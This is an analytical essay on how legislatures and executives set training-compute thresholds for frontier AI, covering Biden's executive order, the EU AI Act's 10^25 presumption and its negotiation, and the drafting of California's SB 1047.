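# Compute thresholds set by legislatures: are elected bodies the right democratic channel for limits on frontier AI?

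## What a compute threshold is, and what makes one democratic

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law. If training an AI model takes more than that, the model or the company behind it comes under special duties. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set it ten times higher, at 10^26, and members of the US Congress disagree over which figure a national law should use. Elected members in each of these places have voted, or may yet vote, on a number that few of them could have worked out themselves. Whether this is a good way for a democracy to limit the most powerful AI systems depends partly on what the number measures and partly on what happens to a company that exceeds it.

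### Counting operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer runs text through the model one token, or word or part of a word, at a time. It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. This process consists of multiplications and additions. Each calculation on two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number performed during training is the model's training compute. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes compute as roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

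FLOP in this sense is a count of operations, while chipmakers advertise a speed, in operations per second. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the fullest defence of the measure, gives the conversion for Nvidia's widely used A100 chip. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that rate comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 in a week would take more than half a million of them. A law review article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. In September 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly gave both the American and the European thresholds in operations "per second", although they are totals built up over weeks or months.

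Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses the formula as the standard approximation and counts only the active parameters in models that switch on some of their parameters for each token.

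Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure for the training budget. That is almost four times the EU's threshold and a little more than a third of the American states' threshold. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), less than a hundredth of Llama's total. A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, has about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took about five times as much compute, because its developers trained it on 120 times as many tokens.

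The formula doesn't specify which computation a law should count. Under a recital of the AI Act, the total includes activities that enhance a model before its release, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total. That estimate predates developers' heavy use of compute in the later stages of training.

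### Why lawmakers chose this measure

Legislators worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, but nobody can measure that danger in a model that does not exist yet. Regulating by capability would be more direct, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for four new institutions to govern AI, notes that people often learn what a system can do only after its training, or even after its release. A company can estimate compute before training starts. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips, and the company has to budget for it, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use. A regulator can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as guarding the model against theft while it is being built.

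The claim that compute tracks danger depends on three correlations: more compute goes with a lower error rate in prediction, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws; a lower error rate tends to go with greater capability; and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each correlation is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Sara Hooker, then head of the research division of the AI company Cohere, went further in a July 2024 paper, arguing that the measure had no clear scientific support. More efficient training methods also make any fixed threshold less useful over time. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute as a first filter to pick out models worth examining, then using closer tests to decide what safeguards each model needs. Regulators already use thresholds this way elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act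 requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

Compute is also harder to game than most alternatives. A developer might adjust a model's score on a particular test without changing the model much, but using less compute with the same methods makes the model worse. And the firms that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs.

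Cost probably mattered as much to politicians as any of this. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated what it cost in early 2024 to reach each threshold. Assuming Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their top speed, he got about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $69 million for 10^26. He then added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the totals to roughly $10 million and $104 million. Many companies had spent the smaller sum on a single run but very few had spent the larger, and Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected.

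A high threshold therefore exempts universities and start-ups without the law having to define either, at least until chips become much cheaper. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047, defended his bill this way. In a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by ABC News, he called 10^26 "a clear way to exclude" models already known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, still objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do".

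### Triggers and red lines

A compute threshold usually works as a trigger, not as the cap that Horowitz's phrase describes. Past a certain number of operations, a developer must notify an authority, test the model or publish a safety plan, and may then carry on. A red line is a capability, a behaviour or a level of risk that the law forbids.

The AI Act contains both use prohibitions and a compute threshold, in separate chapters. One chapter prohibits certain uses of AI, such as manipulating people through subliminal techniques, however little compute the model required. Another sets the 10^25 threshold and the duties that follow from it, and developers who meet their legal duties can lawfully train models above it.

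Industry has produced the closest thing to a general red line for frontier models, the most capable ones of their day. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes "risk thresholds", which are explicit limits on acceptable risk, usually a probability combined with an amount of harm such as deaths or economic damage. Aviation regulators use such limits, for example a maximum chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Forum, whose members are AI companies, considers them hard to apply to AI because nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), Newman, Raman and colleagues observe that prominent AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had largely defined the red lines. So a legislature that enacts a compute threshold may decide whom the government watches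 but still leave companies to decide what is too dangerous to release.

A law can use a compute threshold to ban something. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, points to a US Treasury rule in force since January 2025. The rule bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10^25 operations to train, and requires them to notify the Treasury of others from 10^23 upwards. Even this rule bans only the investment and doesn't limit what the Chinese company may train.

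Some rules fall between a trigger and a red line. Providers above the EU's threshold must reduce the systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models) that they find. That duty can be demanding, but a provider breaks the law by neglecting it, not by passing the threshold. A law can also use a trigger first and a red line later. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers assess the risks of every frontier model and that the result determine how they release it, if at all. In a scheme like that, the compute threshold only determines which models are assessed. Whether anything is off limits depends on who judges the result and what they can do about it.

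### Two kinds of legitimacy, four questions

Political scientists, drawing mostly on Fritz Scharpf's work on the European Union, distinguish two reasons why people might accept a public decision as rightful. Input legitimacy comes from who decided and how. If a state legislature debates a threshold in public and passes it by majority vote, the threshold has input legitimacy even if the number proves to be poor, because voters can remove the legislators who chose it. Output legitimacy comes from how well the decision works. Airline passengers never elected the regulators who set safety limits, but they accept those limits because aeroplanes very rarely crash.

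A parliament has the stronger claim to decide, but an expert agency may be better placed to keep the threshold sensible. Specialists seem reluctant to give the job to any single body. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports on 166 experts who responded to 98 statements, along with a public consultation, in the second half of 2024. Participants generally agreed that multiple stakeholders should set thresholds, and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. This is evidence of what people close to the subject want, but it is not a democratic mandate.

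Four questions make the laws comparable:

1. Who chose the number, and with what mandate?
2. Who can change it, and how fast?
3. Whose influence shaped it?
4. What does crossing it entail?

The question about influence is needed because a legislature can follow every rule of procedure and still adopt a figure that the regulated companies suggested. The question about change matters most for output legitimacy, since training methods improve every year and a threshold that nobody can revise will eventually cover the wrong models.

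### Where 10^26 came from: executive order 14110

The American threshold first gained legal force through an executive order, and Congress had neither debated the number nor voted on it. President Joe Biden signed executive order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. The threshold had a democratic mandate, though a very indirect one, because Biden was elected and based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War.

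The 10^26 threshold in the Federal Register (2023) text was a stopgap. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the defence, energy and foreign affairs departments and the head of national intelligence, and then update them regularly. Until then, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. The text set a separate threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second. Because this threshold measures speed rather than total operations, it may have caused some of the confusion in the press.

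A company that crossed the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model from theft, and what it found when testers tried to make the model misbehave. The test reports had to cover dangers including help with biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The reporting rules did not forbid a company to train or release a model, whatever the tests found. The duty was also hypothetical for much of the order's life, since Heim and Koessler note that as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a general-purpose model above the threshold.

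Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that neither the US nor the EU explained its choice of figure. The US figure, 10^26 FLOP, had appeared in print three months before the order. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues offered it as an example of a line above which a model might have dangerous capabilities, and also as a possible blanket exemption for everything below it. They put the cost of such a run at nearly $100 million or more and said that they had no definite recommendation. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft alongside academics and think-tank researchers. Hooker, later a prominent critic of compute thresholds, was one of them. The timing suggests that the White House may have taken the number from the paper but does not establish it, and several people could have independently chosen a round power of ten just above the compute used for the largest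 models of the day. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that rules built on private companies' expertise might come to favour industry.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, along with dozens of his predecessor's other measures. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records the revocation without discussing the threshold. Ending the rule, like creating it, took only a president's signature. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's executive order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review before release and selects models by their ability to carry out cyber operations, which a classified test will measure, rather than by compute.

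By then the 10^26 threshold no longer depended on a president. Wiener had introduced SB 1047, with its own compute threshold, in February 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. The state laws that followed took the figure the order had used as a placeholder and made it a statutory definition.

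## The EU AI Act: a presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 operations

Unlike Biden's threshold, the EU's is part of a statute, which the European Parliament and the national governments both approved, so on paper it has a much stronger mandate. But the figure was set in closed negotiations and changed by a factor of ten shortly before they ended.

### How the number got into the law

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate AI according to its intended use. Software that screened job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. Models without a particular purpose did not fit this scheme, and the proposal contained no rules for them. When ChatGPT appeared halfway through the legislative process, lawmakers responded by adding a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models (Meyers,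 Schnurr and Larouche, 2025, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*).

The Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, initially wanted rules for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, with the Commission filling in the details. The position Parliament voted for in June 2023 instead put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. It set no compute threshold. Its only requirement on compute was that developers describe the computing power they had used, as RCG, a think tank on global catastrophic risks, pointed out in a paper urging negotiators to classify models by compute.

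The two institutions and the Commission then settled their differences in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings between their negotiators. The first compute threshold to surface was in a restricted note of 28 November 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), drafted by Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency. Spain proposed to presume that any model above 10^26 operations had "high-impact capabilities", and proposed a second presumption for models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Spain gave no reason in the note for either number, though the first matches the threshold in Biden's order of four weeks earlier.

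By 7 December the compute figure was 10^25, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which relays a report from Euractiv, a Brussels outlet whose reporters had seen the compromise document. Somebody had lowered the threshold tenfold within nine days, but the public documents do not seem to show who. It may have been Parliament's negotiators, who had the most obvious motive because Parliament had wanted duties on all foundation models, but this is a guess.

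The change to 10^25 operations brought several models under the presumption, which at 10^26 would probably have covered none then on the market. According to Heim and Koessler, by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially been reported above 10^25, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it too.

On the Monday after the deal, Commission officials told journalists that they had wanted a threshold that would cover the important generative models of the day, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that the officials acknowledged the negotiators had not discussed whether GPT-4 or Gemini would exceed it. There were no official compute figures for those models, and companies would have to work out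 for themselves whether their models exceeded the threshold. The officials added that the number might later go up or down.

In Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, the legislators call training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describe 10^25 operations as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. This explains why they wanted a compute threshold, but not why they chose that figure.

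Elected politicians agreed to the 10^25 threshold. Members of the European Parliament led its side of the talks, and ministers answer to national parliaments. But they agreed in private and without a finished text, at the end of a session that lasted 37 hours, according to *The European AI Act is here!* by Breton (2023), the commissioner responsible. The deal settled the last open topics only at the level of principles and left the drafting to technical staff, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* (2023). Six days after the deal, the lawyers Kristensen, Buckland and colleagues (2023) were still waiting for the consolidated text when they wrote *Agreement reached on the EU AI Act*.

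The full Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. By then the threshold was one detail in a very long law, and it is hard to find any public debate in which a member defended or attacked the figure of 10^25 itself. The number has input legitimacy in a formal sense, because voters can hold the people who adopted it to account, but voters had little chance to hear the case for it beforehand.

### What the lobbying changed

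According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, one of the most heavily lobbied topics of the trilogue was whether to regulate the developers of the underlying models at all. Some of the lobbying came from the largest American companies. In a paper circulated in October 2023, Google (2023) asked negotiators to confine the rules to high-risk applications and to leave the most advanced models to a code of practice written by the Commission with industry and AI experts. It also asked them to drop a proposed tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". It argued that compute thresholds were "unsuitable to determine risk" because they ignored what a model did, and that performance tests would be better.

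European start-ups had more success than the American companies, according to *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University that traces the negotiations from documents, lobbying records and press reports. Wang finds that the EU institutions resisted the American companies until June 2023. From the middle of that year, two European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, began lobbying hard, and their national governments backed them. Wang attributes their success to access that the Americans lacked, the credibility of their technical information and a shared interest in Europe having its own AI companies.

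In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. They feared that heavier duties would stifle innovation in the EU, although Italy was less committed than the other two, according to ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023). Days before the final session, they still did not support Spain's compromise, as Agence Europe's *AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported.

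The drafts are better evidence of how much this changed the Act than anyone's account of the lobbying. Parliament had wanted substantial duties for every foundation model. The final Act reserves the heavy duties for models with systemic risk and asks mainly for documentation and copyright compliance from the rest. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Both the lighter duties for most models and the code of practice were already in Spain's text of 28 November, which its drafters described as containing "only very limited obligations". This was a real retreat from Parliament's position, in the direction the three governments were pushing. But the governments had their own industrial reasons to push, and we can't separate those from the influence of two start-ups by studying a single negotiation.

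The three governments did not get what they had asked for, either. The duties on the most capable models are binding, and the Commission can fine companies that neglect them. After Spain's draft, the compute threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, against industry's wishes. Having 10,000 business users, however, no longer classifies a model automatically. It is now one of several factors the Commission weighs, which helps a company whose model is popular but trained with relatively little compute.

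So the lobbying probably affected the duties and who bears them, but there is little sign that it set the threshold at 10^25. Nor did the lobbying keep Mistral out of the top tier for long. Clark guessed in March 2024 that Mistral Large had cost more than the $10 million he associated with 10^25 operations, and the research institute Epoch AI later counted its successor, Mistral Large 2, among the models above the threshold.

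### From a count of operations to a legal classification

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the legal standard rises as the best models improve. The article's second paragraph sets the compute threshold as a rebuttable presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, unless its provider (the developer or whoever else puts the model on the market) shows otherwise.

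Lawyers disagree about how much the presumption establishes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk. The model would also have to meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk, which covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if those effects can spread widely through products built on the model.

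If a company plans a training run the size of Meta's for Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, Article 52 sets out the procedure that follows.

The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that one to three weeks before its final pre-training run begins, a developer is typically sure it will pass the threshold. They add that such an early notification has limited use for judging risk because there is no model to test yet.

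The company may argue with its notification that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the company. If the Commission finds that the arguments are not sufficiently supported, it rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of models with this classification.

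The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, set out in Annex XIII, include training compute as well as the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, and its numbers of business and individual users. A provider may later ask for a reassessment.

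The protein-generating model ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, partly because of its unusual inputs and outputs. A protein model might be dangerous at a scale where a chatbot would not be, and a single threshold for all models can't reflect that. Biden's order addressed this by setting a lower threshold for biological data. The EU relies instead on the Commission's judgement, and the Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is "general-purpose".

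The Act did not specify how to tell whether a model is general-purpose or how to treat companies that modify somebody else's model, so officials proposed compute thresholds for both. In a 2025 working paper, which Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* describes, the Commission's AI Office proposed to presume that a model is general-purpose if it generates text or images and took more than 10^22 operations to train. The Commission's final guidelines, whose evolution Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) follows, appeared on 18 July 2025 and raised the figure to 10^23. The working paper would also have treated a company that modified a model as the provider of a systemic-risk model if its changes alone used more than a third of 10^25 operations, though the AI Office knew of no modification that large.

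These guidelines are not binding, and the AI Office called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". But they show that a legislature that writes one compute threshold into law can end up with several, most of which no elected body has voted on.

The presumption depends on companies counting their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies reliance on self-reported figures as a weakness of compute rules in general. Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest requiring each developer to calculate its total training compute twice, once from the chips used and the hours they ran, and once from the size of the model and its training data. If the two results differ widely, the regulator has a reason to ask questions. They also propose protected channels for whistleblowers and closer scrutiny of any model that performs suspiciously well for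 its declared compute. Finding an undeclared training run is harder, and they doubt that the Commission has clear legal authority to demand cloud providers' records.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Classification forbids nothing. Article 55 adds four duties to those that every general-purpose model carries. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave;
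- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and tampering.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) commends the EU for using compute mainly to pick out models for scrutiny rather than to decide whether a company may release them. That decision requires judging how much risk is tolerable, and the Act sets no figure for tolerable risk, such as a maximum probability of a mass-casualty attack.

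The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the AI Office published in July 2025, lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that signs the safety chapter commits to setting out in writing, in advance and in measurable terms, which levels of risk it will accept and why they are appropriate. It then assesses its own model against those levels and commits to going ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply, and the AI Office has told them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

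In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) objects that lawmakers have in this way let the companies that create systemic risk define it. On Carey's account, lawmakers added the concept late, as a stand-in for their own uncertainty about what the models might do. The arrangement has some merit, since the companies know their models best and nobody in government had a better figure to offer. But it is hard to reconcile with the democratic case for the Act, because Parliament and the Council decided which models deserve attention and left the more important decision about what is too dangerous to the regulated firms, subject to the Commission's supervision.

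If the Commission's own evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, and it can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such an order would work as a red line for one model, set by officials after evaluating it. A provider that breaks the rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The more familiar maximum of 7% or €35 million applies to the Act's true red lines, the prohibited uses.

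### How the Commission can change the threshold

Parliament and the Council let the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new legislative procedure. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the act, and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection in Parliament requires a majority of all its members, not just of those voting. If neither institution objects, the new threshold takes effect without a vote.

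This procedure gives Parliament more say than it might have had. Spain's November 2023 draft provided for implementing acts, another kind of secondary rule. Committees of national officials supervise the Commission when it adopts these acts, and Parliament has no veto. The Council preferred them because they would involve the member states more closely, but its presidency had already warned the ambassadors that it might have to give way in some cases, and it did so on the threshold.

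Parliament can veto the Commission's number but can't substitute its own or make the Commission propose one. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold, which would leave 10^25 in place until a new law changed it. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The Commission must update the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Act sets no formula or fixed review date for this, so in practice the Commission decides when an update is necessary.

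### Calls for an update

The threshold came under pressure before the duties attached to it applied. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a model that rivalled the best American ones. That model was built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that officials were watching two developments: large numbers of models were probably above the threshold already, and DeepSeek had shown that a company could reach the frontier with less compute.

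The Commission should raise the threshold if too many models exceed it, but lower it, or stop relying on it, if dangerous models can stay below it.

Erben, Negele and two colleagues, including Heim, the compute threshold's most thorough defender, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, the number in Spain's draft of November 2023. At 10^25, they argued, the Commission would spend its limited capacity on older models that probably pose no systemic risk, when it should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They recommended reviewing the figure twice a year. They also suggested the option of tying the threshold to the industry's growth, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run. A model like DeepSeek's would fall below a higher threshold even more easily, but they could answer that the Commission can designate such models individually.

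Meyers and colleagues, writing for a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, doubted that any compute threshold would be adequate and asked the AI Office to reconsider the role of such thresholds altogether. Developers can now train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation, to get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

The Commission was slow to take up the question. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. These choices fit together poorly, because the Commission needs those criteria to catch dangerous models below the threshold, and a higher threshold would leave more models there. In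 April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not yet committed to one. There is no sign that it has adopted a new figure since.

The number of models affected has kept growing. LexisNexis listed Mistral Large 2, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that Epoch AI placed above the threshold while the Code of Practice was still being drafted. In April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the total at more than 30 in May, though this figure is second-hand. The exact total is uncertain, but it is well above the handful that Heim and Koessler found in July 2024 and in line with Clark's prediction.

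Lawmakers had an opportunity to change the number themselves. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) followed in April, and the amendments took effect that summer. They deal mostly with high-risk uses. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes lighter requirements for AI in machinery and a narrower notion of a "safety component". *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes a new division of supervisory work between the AI Office and national authorities. Parliament and the Council spent months amending the Act while governments were complaining about the compute threshold, but they appear to have kept the figure and left any change to the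 Commission.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The threshold was still 10^25 operations at that point. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

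## California's SB 1047: passed by the legislature, vetoed by the governor

The EU's negotiators changed their threshold in private, but in California anyone could follow the threshold from draft to draft. Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, published an outline of his bill in September 2023. In February 2024 he introduced the full text, which used the same threshold as Biden's order. Over the next seven months legislators amended the bill ten times, and six committees and both houses voted for it before Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

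### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have estimated the cost themselves, using the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

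The cost test made the real threshold higher than 10^26. At the early-2024 prices that Clark used, excluding his allowance for failed runs, $100 million would have paid for nearly 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If the price of computing had halved, a company could have used almost 3 × 10^26 without being covered by the bill.

Before training a covered model, the bill required developers to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check. They had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed. Before releasing the model, they had to test whether it could cause serious harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and from 2026 an independent auditor would check their compliance every year. Data centres had duties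 too, including finding out whether a customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model intended to do so.

### The ban on release

In all of these duties the threshold works as a trigger. One clause went further. It prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as any of the following:

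- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
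- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It did not specify how many deaths count as mass casualties.

This clause is a red line, and the compute threshold only determined whose models it applied to. (New York's legislature later passed a similar clause.) The weak point is the word "unreasonable", because the bill did not say how probable a harm had to be for the risk to count as unreasonable. The developer would have made the first judgement and would not have needed an official's approval to release a model. If the Attorney General disagreed and sued, a court would have decided. The court would have had to consider several factors in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety protocol compared with those of companies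 with comparable models. Industry practice would therefore have helped to determine where the line lay, but a judge would have made the final decision, which is a stronger check than the EU's code of practice provides.

The penalties would have been modest for companies of this size. The Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if the compute cost $100 million. Developers would probably have worried more about an injunction, a court order that could stop a release.

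### How the text changed

The ban was originally broader. The text that the California Legislature published on 8 April 2024 also barred a developer from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. A developer could avoid this and most other duties by certifying that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such capabilities. A ban on training would stop a dangerous model from existing, so nobody could steal it, but it would require judging the model before anyone could test it.

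The April text also covered more models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to models that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. As training methods improved, the second test would have covered models trained with less compute.

Wiener removed the performance test in June and added the $100 million condition, as the California Legislature's text of 5 June shows. Critics had worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 and that the performance test would catch smaller developers, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Supporters of regulation replied that the change would weaken the law and shorten its useful life.

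Two weeks later, the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption for models that developers had certified as safe, along with the ban on starting to train. In its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee said that the bill "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold". This was accurate because the remaining ban depended on risk, and the committee expected it to apply only in extreme cases.

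The last big round of amendments came in August. Anthropic had proposed some of them, and Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quotes Wiener as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and false statements about compliance would no longer count as perjury. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would have to show "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American negligence law, instead of the "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe required by earlier drafts.

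Judging by the bill's purpose, I think the penalty change mattered most, because a company that skipped its safety tests but caused no harm would have paid no fine.

Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. Earlier drafts required developers to send their safety protocols and audit reports only to the regulator, but the amended bill required them to publish redacted versions. It also allowed penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

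### Who could have changed the threshold

The Frontier Model Division's most important tasks went to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state department. The bill required the agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating the 10^26 threshold and the one for fine-tuning. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous, what thresholds federal rules used, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. If it missed the deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force.

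A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and cybersecurity. Leaders of the two houses would have chosen the other four. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

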